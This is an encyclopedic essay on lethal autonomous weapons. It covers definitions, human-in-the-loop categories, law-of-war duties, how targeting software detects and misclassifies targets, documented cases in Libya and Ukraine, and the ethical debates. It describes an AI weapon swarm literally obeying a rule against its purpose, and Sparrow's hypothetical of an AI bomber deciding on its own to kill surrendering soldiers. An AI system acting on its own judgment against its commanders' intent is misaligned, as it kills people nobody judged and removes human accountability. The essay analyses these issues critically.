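# Rules and human values as limits on autonomous AI systems, with autonomous weapons as the main case

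## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to restrict them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Drones, missiles, gun turrets and boats can all qualify, with or without artificial intelligence (AI). Militaries have had some of these weapons for decades, for example to shoot down incoming missiles or attack radar stations. Newer ones use image recognition, and reports from the war in Ukraine describe drones that killed people even though nobody had chosen the individual target. Diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva, who have discussed the matter for more than a decade, use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

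People can limit an autonomous AI system from outside, through laws, orders, tests or contracts, or build limits into it as programmed rules or trained values. Weapons are a hard test for both methods because deaths from a mistaken strike cannot be reversed. People disagree about whether values can be enforced in this field and whether they must be.

### A definition by function

Many other definitions of an autonomous weapon resemble the one written by the US Department of Defense. Its current policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines it as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. This wording has barely changed since November 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists reported on the first version, which said "a human operator".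 It may change now, since President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, applies nearly the same test. The ICRC (2026) holds that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, because the surroundings trigger the strike. Sensors take readings, and software compares them with a target profile, the set of readings that the weapon treats as a target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) lists heat, movement, shape and speed as typical elements of a profile. "Selecting" a target here means finding a match, which need not involve anything like deliberation, or even AI.

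A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot picks the target and fires, even if the pilot is a thousand kilometres away and uses software for navigation. The Pentagon also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which may track a target, home in on it or time the shot, provided that an operator has selected that particular target or group of targets. Many guided missiles fall into this category.

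A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person who decides. Because it launches nothing itself, it is not usually considered a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, challenges that view. It argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and times strikes can select and engage targets in exactly the sense the US definition requires. Bondar and Mande expect such software to do this without an operator soon, and they want the definition to cover it as well as the drone that carries the explosive. Their argument is strong for software that directs strikes on its own but weaker when a person really examines the software's proposals, so much depends on how well the person examines them.

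Landmines are hard to classify. After someone arms a mine and leaves, a footstep can set it off weeks later with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) therefore counts landmines among the old weapons that the standard definition covers, along with missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar. A mine does differ from an armed drone in important ways, since it stays where someone laid it and its "profile" may be no more than a weight on a plate, but these are differences of degree. In practice, administrative rules separate the two. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive. Internationally, mines have their own protocol under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also take place. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. Governments still disagree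 about how much a legal definition should cover.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and scholars often sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it, and striking.

A weapon with a human in the loop does not attack until a person acts. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. An operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which draws on a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive.

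With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's automatic defence against a volley of missiles works this way when a crew member supervises it. The crew can't approve each shot in time, but they can switch the system off if it starts firing at the wrong targets. The Pentagon calls such weapons "operator-supervised" and still classes them as autonomous.

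When the human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack after launch. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first lethal case, in which ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers whom AI had identified as targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area chosen for the attack.

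These labels are useful, but they are not agreed legal classes, and writers use them in conflicting ways. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous", which the Pentagon does not. It also describes a hypothetical sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area but that a commander can turn off. The entry classes this gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself. It puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in the same category because, although people may be allowed to intervene, they monitor and react far more slowly than the machine. On that view, the warship above belongs in a different category, even though its hardware is the same. The disagreement is substantive, because the value of a stop button depends on how much time and information the person beside it has.

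An observer also cannot always tell a weapon's category from the machine itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius as a weapon with an operator on the loop, but its users reportedly keep an operator in the loop. In Libya, government forces used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the drone had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as well as its capacity to do so.

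The United States has no general rule requiring a human in the loop, though public debate often assumes it does. The phrase never appeared in the 2012 policy, as CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Pentagon instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials describe current practice in stronger terms. One told Bloomberg News in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. However, the same article describes a targeting doctrine, approved that April, that anticipates AI starting actions while people monitor it, an arrangement in which humans are on the loop.

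### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought. It includes the Geneva Conventions and applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapons. Three of its duties directly concern attacks. Suppose a commander learns that an enemy truck full of ammunition is parked on a street beside a bakery.

The rule of distinction requires her to attack only military targets. The truck is a military target, but the bakery and its customers are not, and she may not attack the truck if it turns out to be carrying flour. The rule of proportionality requires her to call off the attack if she expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Destroying the ammunition might justify breaking a shop window, but destroying a nearly empty truck would be much harder to justify if it killed twenty people queuing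 for bread. The rule of precautions requires her to take feasible care beforehand, such as verifying what the truck is carrying, considering a smaller warhead, and waiting until the shop has closed if the truck is likely to stay.

Software that recognises trucks helps with part of the first duty. Much of the rest depends on facts that a picture of the truck can't show, such as how badly the enemy needs the ammunition or when the bakery closes.

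All three duties bind states and people. An autonomous weapon, like an artillery shell, has no legal duties to breach. The Department of Defense therefore requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. In remarks that appear in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that objects cannot answer for what goes wrong.

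A commander who launches a weapon that searches for ammunition trucks by itself remains answerable for an attack on a truck she never saw, in a street she did not choose. Before launch, she has to judge proportionality for every strike the weapon might plausibly make. She can do that for an empty stretch of sea, but it may be impossible in a town, which is why so many proposed rules restrict where and for how long such weapons can be used.

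### Limits outside the machine and limits inside it

An external limit binds the people who build, buy, approve or use a system. It can be a ban, such as the CCW's prohibition of blinding laser weapons. A milder limit lets a commander use a weapon only in a given zone and for a given time. A rule can also require approval from named people. Under the US directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the military fields them, though supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons are exempt. A contract between a supplier and an army can also restrict how a system is used. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Association's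 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions.

An internal limit is a property of the system itself. It may be a programmed rule, which engineers write explicitly into the software, such as an instruction not to release the warhead if the system is outside a specified area. It may also be a trained value, a tendency that developers instil in a learning system through examples and feedback. A language model that declines to help plan an attack on a hospital has a trained limit, although no line of its code mentions hospitals.

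The same restriction can be both an external and an internal limit. The Pentagon requires its autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intends. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get input from an operator. This requirement is an external limit on the weapon's designers, who comply by building an internal limit into the weapon.

External and internal limits fail in different ways. An external limit works only as long as people respect it. According to Just Security, some weapons already capable of full autonomy are kept semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A new order would be enough to let them operate with full autonomy. An internal limit is built into the weapon, so it still applies when jamming has cut the radio link and no commander can intervene. But it depends on accurate sensor data. A drone with wrong position data can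 attack the wrong village while complying with its area rule. Whoever controls the software can also remove the limit.

Even with accurate sensors and honest users, following a rule literally may not achieve its purpose. Just Security gives an example based on US policy, which lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A brigade spots such a formation and sends a swarm of drones, but when they arrive twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Read literally, the policy lets the swarm hunt them one by one, since these are the tanks the operator selected. But the rule was meant to ensure that a human judged the attack, and the human judged an attack on a column in the open. If one tank now stands against the wall of a farmhouse with a family inside, the swarm can attack it while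 following its instructions literally, even though nobody has judged that attack.

A requirement that weapons follow the value behind a rule can be hard to check, even when people share that value. Nearly everyone in the debate favours human judgement over the use of force, yet "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. That is a fair reason, but it means that two inspectors could disagree about whether the same drone passes, with nothing in the text to settle the matter. The Pentagon is evidently aware of the general problem, since its directive instructs officials to turn the department's ethical principles for AI into "concrete, testable requirements". This looks feasible for some principles. One calls for the ability to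 switch off a system that misbehaves, and a tester can try the switch. A test that would show that personnel had used "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is less obvious.

The swarm lacked what AI researchers call alignment, which means that an AI system's behaviour follows the intentions and values of the people it should serve, even in situations nobody foresaw. An aligned swarm would have done what the commander would have wanted once the tanks had scattered, which might have been to hold off and ask. The definition does not specify whom the system should serve, and this is a serious omission in war. A weapon that carried out the wishes of a commander intent on massacre would be aligned with him, but its use would be a crime. A weapon that people could trust to operate on its own would therefore need to follow the law as well as its user's intentions and values.

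### Key dates

- 21 November 2012: The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09, with its definition of an autonomous weapon system.
- 2013: The CCW's member states agree to hold expert talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems.
- 2017: A formal Group of Governmental Experts takes over the talks in Geneva.
- May 2021: The ICRC recommends that states adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons.
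- 2024: Ukrainian drones kill at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, probably the first deaths from a fully autonomous drone attack.
- November 2026: A CCW review conference gives the experts two more years and leaves open whether the result will be binding, the Turkish broadcaster A News reports.

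## How a weapon finds and attacks a target without an operator

Before an autonomous attack, people decide what the weapon will look for, where, and for how long. Software then works through a series of steps, each using the result of the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the strike. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks that use a road forty kilometres behind the front. She has a small winged drone with a camera, a computer and a warhead, and she expects jamming to cut its radio link soon after launch.

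### From launch to strike

The commander first sets an area, a time and a target profile. The area might be a five-kilometre stretch of the road, and the time might be the first hour after dawn. The profile is harder to specify because nobody can describe every view of a tank as a list of measurements. Engineers therefore train a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, on many labelled pictures of tanks and other things, so the commander only has to pick the class "tank". Her settings can be wrong before the drone takes off. If her information is a day old, the road she believes is a military supply route may now be full of families leaving a town.

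The drone then has to find the road. Armies jam satellite navigation as well as radio links, so some drones compare their camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Russian drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried such pictures, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. If a drone matches the images incorrectly, perhaps because snow has covered the fields, it can fly to the wrong road and search for targets there. One of the experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

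Once the drone is over the right road, its software has to detect objects in a stream of images. It draws a box around each patch that might be a vehicle. Trees and smoke can hide a tank, and a distant one fills only a few pixels. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that developers had extended the range at which drones in Ukraine recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. A drone flying straight at a target at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36, so the longer range leaves much more time to correct a mistake.

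The classifier gives each box a score for each class, such as 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "tractor". If the score for "tank" exceeds a threshold people have set, the vehicle matches the profile. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such a system compares images with examples it received earlier and does not understand the situation the way an operator does.

A high score can still be wrong. A tracked excavator may resemble a tank from above, and armies build inflatable decoys to look like tanks. If the training pictures showed only clean tanks in summer, the software may miss a tank under snow or under a home-made steel cage. It may also give a high score to something unlike anything in the pictures, because many classifiers have to divide their score among the classes they know. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human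 eye, but only if developers keep supplying it with new data from the battlefield. People in Zaporizhzhia have tried to confuse image recognition by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Tracking links the boxes in successive images so that the software treats the vehicle it detects now as the one it detected a moment ago. It produces the vehicle's path and a prediction of where the vehicle will be next. If a tank drives behind a barn and a bus comes out on the other side, the software may attach the tank's track to the bus. It will then label the bus "tank" unless it classifies the vehicle again.

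When several tracks match the profile, a selection rule picks one, such as the nearest or the highest-scoring. The software can also check that the target is inside the permitted area and that the time limit has not passed. It usually cannot check whether an attack is still lawful. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but a tank whose crew has climbed out with raised hands looks much the same as it did a minute earlier. The tank may also have broken down beside a queue of civilians. Engineers could train software to recognise a white flag, but they would have to anticipate the many other ways people surrender, and an enemy could imitate the signal.

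Finally, guidance software steers the drone towards the predicted position and a fuse sets off the warhead. A gust of wind or a power line can spoil the approach, and someone may walk up to the tank in the last few seconds. An operator watching the video could turn the drone away if the radio link still worked, but without it only a built-in check can stop the attack.

### Why most of the "tanks" may not be tanks

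A classifier with impressive test results can still pick mostly wrong targets when real targets are rare. Take some invented numbers. Over a day, 1,000 vehicles use the commander's road, and 10 of them are tanks. The classifier detects 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. On average it flags 9.5 tanks (95% of 10) and 19.8 other vehicles (2% of 990). The share of its "tanks" that really are tanks is therefore

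9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 32%.

A drone that attacked the first vehicle it flagged would hit something other than a tank about two times in three, even if its classifier performed as well as it had in tests. Lorries, buses and tractors so outnumber tanks that a small error rate among them produces more false matches than a high success rate among the tanks produces correct ones. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were tanks, as might happen on a road that an armoured brigade had taken over, the same classifier would flag 475 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so 98% of the vehicles it flagged would be tanks. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without knowing how common tanks are where the weapon will search.

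Raising the threshold reduces wrong strikes but misses more tanks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stricter setting detects 80% of tanks and wrongly flags 0.2% of other vehicles. Each day it would flag 8 tanks and about 2 other vehicles, so about four in five strikes would hit tanks. But it would miss an average of two tanks a day, compared with one every two days at the looser setting. Someone has to decide how many wrong strikes to accept for each additional tank hit, which is a moral and legal judgement even if the weapon receives it as a number in a settings file.

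A second check of each vehicle is likely to repeat many of the first check's mistakes, because an excavator that resembles a tank in one image usually resembles one in the next. If the errors in the two checks were independent, which is rare, only about 0.4 of the 19.8 wrongly flagged vehicles would pass the second check, and 96% of the remaining "tanks" would be real. Sending more drones has the same weakness, because a hundred drones with identical software will tend to make the same mistake about the same excavator, whereas a hundred pilots probably would not.

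### Ship guns and radar hunters

Older autonomous weapons avoid much of this problem because few harmless things match their target profiles. A warship's defence gun uses radar to search for objects flying fast towards the ship, regardless of their appearance. On the open sea in wartime, such an object is probably a missile. But a wrong match can be deadly, as when US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

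The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s, hunts air-defence radars. Soldiers launch it from the ground into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours. This matters because crews often switch their radars off to avoid attack. According to a 2021 Verge article included in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Harpy detects the radio signals that such radars send out and dives onto any radar it finds. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but that an AI system might mistake the child for a soldier. He called image recognition "highly brittle", citing a study in which changing a single pixel altered the result. He said it was an open question how often such errors happen in real use.

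A narrow target profile solves only part of the problem. The Harpy's sensor can detect a transmitting radar but not a hospital next to it, so the people who choose the area have to rule that out. In 2021 the ICRC told the Geneva experts that militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against certain kinds of military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. It also reported military interest in attacking more kinds of targets over larger areas and longer periods, including in towns. Each of these changes makes errors more likely, because either the sensor encounters more harmless objects or conditions have more time to change after the commander assesses them.

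### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives into its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using image recognition. It became famous through two paragraphs in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo. The paragraphs describe a 2020 offensive in which forces of the Government of National Accord, backed by Turkey, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops.

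The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or the "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. Loitering munitions circle over an area before they attack. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

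The passage does not establish that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, although newspapers took it to mean that. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapons made which attacks, and the panel did not state that any particular attack had taken place without a link. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the panel had not specified whether anyone was killed. The panel did mention "significant casualties", but in context the phrase seems to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, although The Verge took it to mean the forces themselves.

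Even the label "autonomous" may cover different kinds of weapon. The panel also lists the Harpy among the weapons that reached the government side in breach of the embargo, so some of the "other loitering munitions" may have been of this older type, which homes in on radar signals.

Experts disagreed about this wording. Kallenborn thought it "heavily" implied that the attack used machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had been, and his position fits the evidence best. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles had taken part in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon, according to Rešlová. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised learning algorithms that could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report,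 it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements could be true, because recognising a person and attacking without approval are different functions, but STM had a commercial interest in each.

### Finishing an attack after the link has gone

The case for autonomy in Ukraine is largely practical. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can break. They also take a lot of people to operate. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides on the attack.

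Target lock is the most common answer to jamming. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and the drone's software then follows it and corrects the course. If the link fails, the drone still hits the target the operator chose. The equipment can be simple. CSIS's May 2025 event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* described a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that gives an ordinary drone autonomous navigation and guidance over the last stretch of the flight.

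Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that target lock is "very useful", according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. His example was the Hornet, a medium-range drone that its operator controls through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite just before impact, so the drone may have to finish the attack without its operator even when nobody is jamming it. Russia appears to have similar technology. The Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says that new versions of the Russian Geran and Molniya drones recognise targets and guide themselves at the end of the flight, according to The Strategist.

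CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, although the strikes are not very precise. These figures are strong evidence that autonomy helps a drone reach its target, but they don't measure how well software chooses targets. With target lock, a person has already chosen the target, so the Pentagon would class most of these weapons as semi-autonomous. The tracker can still jump to another object, or the situation can change after the drone loses its link to the operator.

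Some attacks are harder to classify. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones to the edges of Russian air bases in trucks and said they hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. If that is accurate, the software did more than follow an object that a pilot had marked, although people had still chosen the bases and planned the routes.

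Accounts of the Hornet differ on whether it chooses its own targets. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). A Hornet used in this way would be an autonomous weapon. Zhluktenko says that people choose the target and that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. The drone may have two modes, or Brown may have been describing what it could do rather than how units use it. Zhluktenko is closer to daily practice, but he speaks as a member of the armed forces that use the weapon.

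### Drones that choose for themselves

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said in March 2025 that "killer robots" had not yet arrived on the Ukrainian battlefield (GZERO Media, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 attack near Bakhmut, unless one attack by ten drones is too small to count as deployment.

A year later, Bondar (2026) changed her assessment, concluding in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. In the field, V2Us flew through jamming, selected targets and moved in groups, apparently using visual markings to coordinate.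 "Likely" seems right because the physical evidence is good but comes from Ukraine, and observers on the ground have to infer from a drone's movements that it has selected a target.

The most detailed case is a strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The attackers used cheap, mass-produced Molniya drones. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and code.

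The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but they do not show that the drones chose their targets. A drone without a radio could fly to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The evidence for that choice is in the code, which the experts said showed what kinds of objects developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack. They believe that a person programmed it to fly to the gas station and that the software then picked the final target, such as a propane tank.

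Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wrecks of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. The newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographed modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not identify the software that ran on them. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Her own study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so mainly the documentation is new.

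How much the drone decided is also debatable. If the gas station was the target, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, which is close to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. If each propane tank was a target, the software selected the targets. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so poor target recognition does not seem to have caused these deaths in either case. A decision not to send a self-guiding explosive to a gas station in a city would have prevented them.

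Ukraine has run similar trials. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. By late August 2026, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

In its mid-2026 paper, CSIS describes the V2U as fully autonomous but maintains that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". Both claims can be true because end-to-end autonomy is a higher standard. It requires a drone that is given only a goal and then plans its own route, finds its target and chooses how to strike. The Zaporizhzhia drones would not meet that standard because they followed a programmed course, but they could still meet the US definition, which does not require a weapon to plan its own route.

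Claims about other wars are often much vaguer. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists at the Geneva conference in November 2026 said drones able to strike on their own had already been in use in some conflict zones, though not widely. The article names no war or incident, so it doesn't show that autonomous strikes took place in Sudan or the Middle East. Israel's Lavender software, often mentioned in discussions of Gaza, was a decision-support system because it proposed targets to people.

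Footage of an attack rarely shows whether a person was in control. Wreckage can reveal more, but only if it survives and investigators can read the software. In Zaporizhzhia, they could read it because it was unencrypted.

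## The moral arguments over letting machines decide to kill

Objections to autonomous weapons often start from a broader claim that people must hold an AI system to human values if it can do grave, irreversible harm quickly and on a large scale. This claim depends on several premises, some weaker than others.

### Must machines follow human values where harm is grave?

Set out step by step, the argument is as follows:

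- In some fields an AI system can do grave harm that nobody can undo.
- It can act too fast, or in too many places at once, for a person to step in before the harm occurs.
- Rules written in advance will not cover every situation the system meets.
- A system that only follows rules will therefore sometimes do grave harm without breaking any of them.
- So people must either get the system to act on the values behind the rules or keep it out of the field.

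The conclusion leaves two options, building the values into the machine or keeping the machine out of the decision, and people who quote the argument often mention only one. If nobody knows how to build the values in reliably, the argument favours keeping the machine out.

Failing to fire can be as irreversible as a mistaken strike, because a warship's crew may die if the ship's gun does not fire at a real missile. Having a machine hold fire is safe only when waiting does little harm. This is often true of attacks, since a commander can usually go after the same tanks the next day, but it is seldom true of defence against a weapon already in the air.

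The premise about speed is stronger. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for arms control on robots, draws a comparison in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones share index. Prices regained most of the loss the same day. Two sides' autonomous weapons could set each other off just as quickly, but the deaths they caused could not be reversed.

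In some settings, rules are clearly enough without values. A warship's missile-defence gun does not need to understand why civilians matter if none are nearby. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, similarly thought that a machine limited to returning fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the law (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013). But he doubted that a machine could tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

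Asaro contrasts the law of war with chess. The rules of chess settle whether a move is legal, but a rule against "excessive" civilian harm has to be interpreted for each attack, and the right interpretation can change within a day. Some philosophers go further and hold that moral reasoning can't be codified at all, a view that *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes and rejects. Even if they are right, their objection applies mainly to programmed rules. A system that learns from examples doesn't need a complete written code of ethics, though its makers then have to work out what it learned.

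One drawback of moving from rules to values is that a programmed limit is easier to test. But rules are enough only to the extent that people control the machine's surroundings, and they control very little in a town at war.

Rules also leave out conduct that is better than the law requires. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is running away, but some soldiers let him go. Heyns worried about replacing people with machines that engineers calibrate to the legal minimum, since such machines would never show that mercy.

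Deciding whose values should count is harder in war than in medicine or banking, because the people an autonomous system affects include enemies trying to kill its users. The law of war is the obvious candidate for a shared standard, since enemies have signed the same treaties. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the law's principles derive from basic moral principles and that governments may not reinterpret them to keep ahead in an arms race.

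The law of war does not state how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given military gain, and two conscientious commanders can disagree. Asaro holds that no fixed value exists to look up, because the judgement itself partly sets the values. If he is right, an engineer who programs in a number makes the moral decision for every commander who later uses the weapon, without knowing anything about their attacks. Since someone must exercise discretion either way, it is better left to a person who knows the circumstances and can be called to account.

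### Dignity

Heyns thought that using autonomous weapons might still be wrong even if engineers solved these problems and the weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. On the view he set out, a human being has to make the decision to take a life and bear the weight of having made it, whether the person killed is an enemy soldier or a civilian. He called this an "overriding consideration", meaning that if it is wrong to let machines decide, no degree of accuracy can make up for it.

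Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the right to due process, which he understands as a right to have people consider whether a rule fits one's case. A court that replaced its judges with software would violate this right even if the software made fewer mistakes, and he thinks a decision to kill requires at least as much human thought as a court ruling. He infers a duty not to give any machine the authority to start using lethal force. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, adds that these weapons reduce people to data points and cannot understand the value of a human life.

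An obvious reply is that an artillery shell does not understand it either. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow tried to distinguish autonomous weapons from shells and missiles, and in *Robots and Respect* (2016) he defended the idea that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for the enemy. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction illusory. Soldiers who shell a wood at night kill people nobody has seen, let alone considered as individuals, yet few people think this alone makes artillery an insult to human dignity.

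The best answer to the artillery comparison is that a gunner chooses a place and a moment, so she can at least consider who is likely to be there. Someone who sends a drone to search a district for six hours cannot do this for the people it will encounter in the fifth hour. The difference is real but one of degree. It shrinks as the search area gets smaller and the time shorter, and it nearly disappears for a drone that attacks a known column ten minutes after launch.

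The comparison with courts is weaker than it first appears, because a defendant gets a hearing and an enemy soldier never does. The law of war allows an army to kill him because he is a soldier, even while he sleeps, and does not require anyone to consider him as an individual. Police, by contrast, may generally kill only to stop a particular person from threatening life. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that Heyns later called uncrewed force an "affront to human dignity" in the context of law enforcement, where his argument is much stronger.

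A villager might have a 2% chance of dying if soldiers clear her village and a 1% chance if machines do it. It would be odd to tell her that the more dangerous option shows her greater respect. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that some ways of treating people are wrong even if the victims would accept them to be safer. The two sides disagree about whether dignity is one human interest among others, which saving lives can outweigh, or a limit on what anyone may do to a person, however many lives that would save.

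Philosophers have not settled whether the case for banning autonomous weapons should rest on dignity, and Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that several of them object to this approach. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether the weapons could meet a standard of basic respect under some conditions. Dignity seems to give a reason against weapons that hunt people over large areas, but hardly any against a gun that shoots down missiles. The Red Cross would draw a similar line in law by banning autonomous weapons that target people.

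### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked readers to imagine an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI is working properly, knows that the soldiers are surrendering, and has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, a court would try him for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be tried when an AI made the decision.

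Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned buyers about the risk, or if the machine has learned so much since it left the factory that they could neither predict nor control what it did. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the machine, as she would with artillery, but the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish her for its choices. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless it can be punished, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer that would move us to pity. A machine with that capacity would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person's life at risk.

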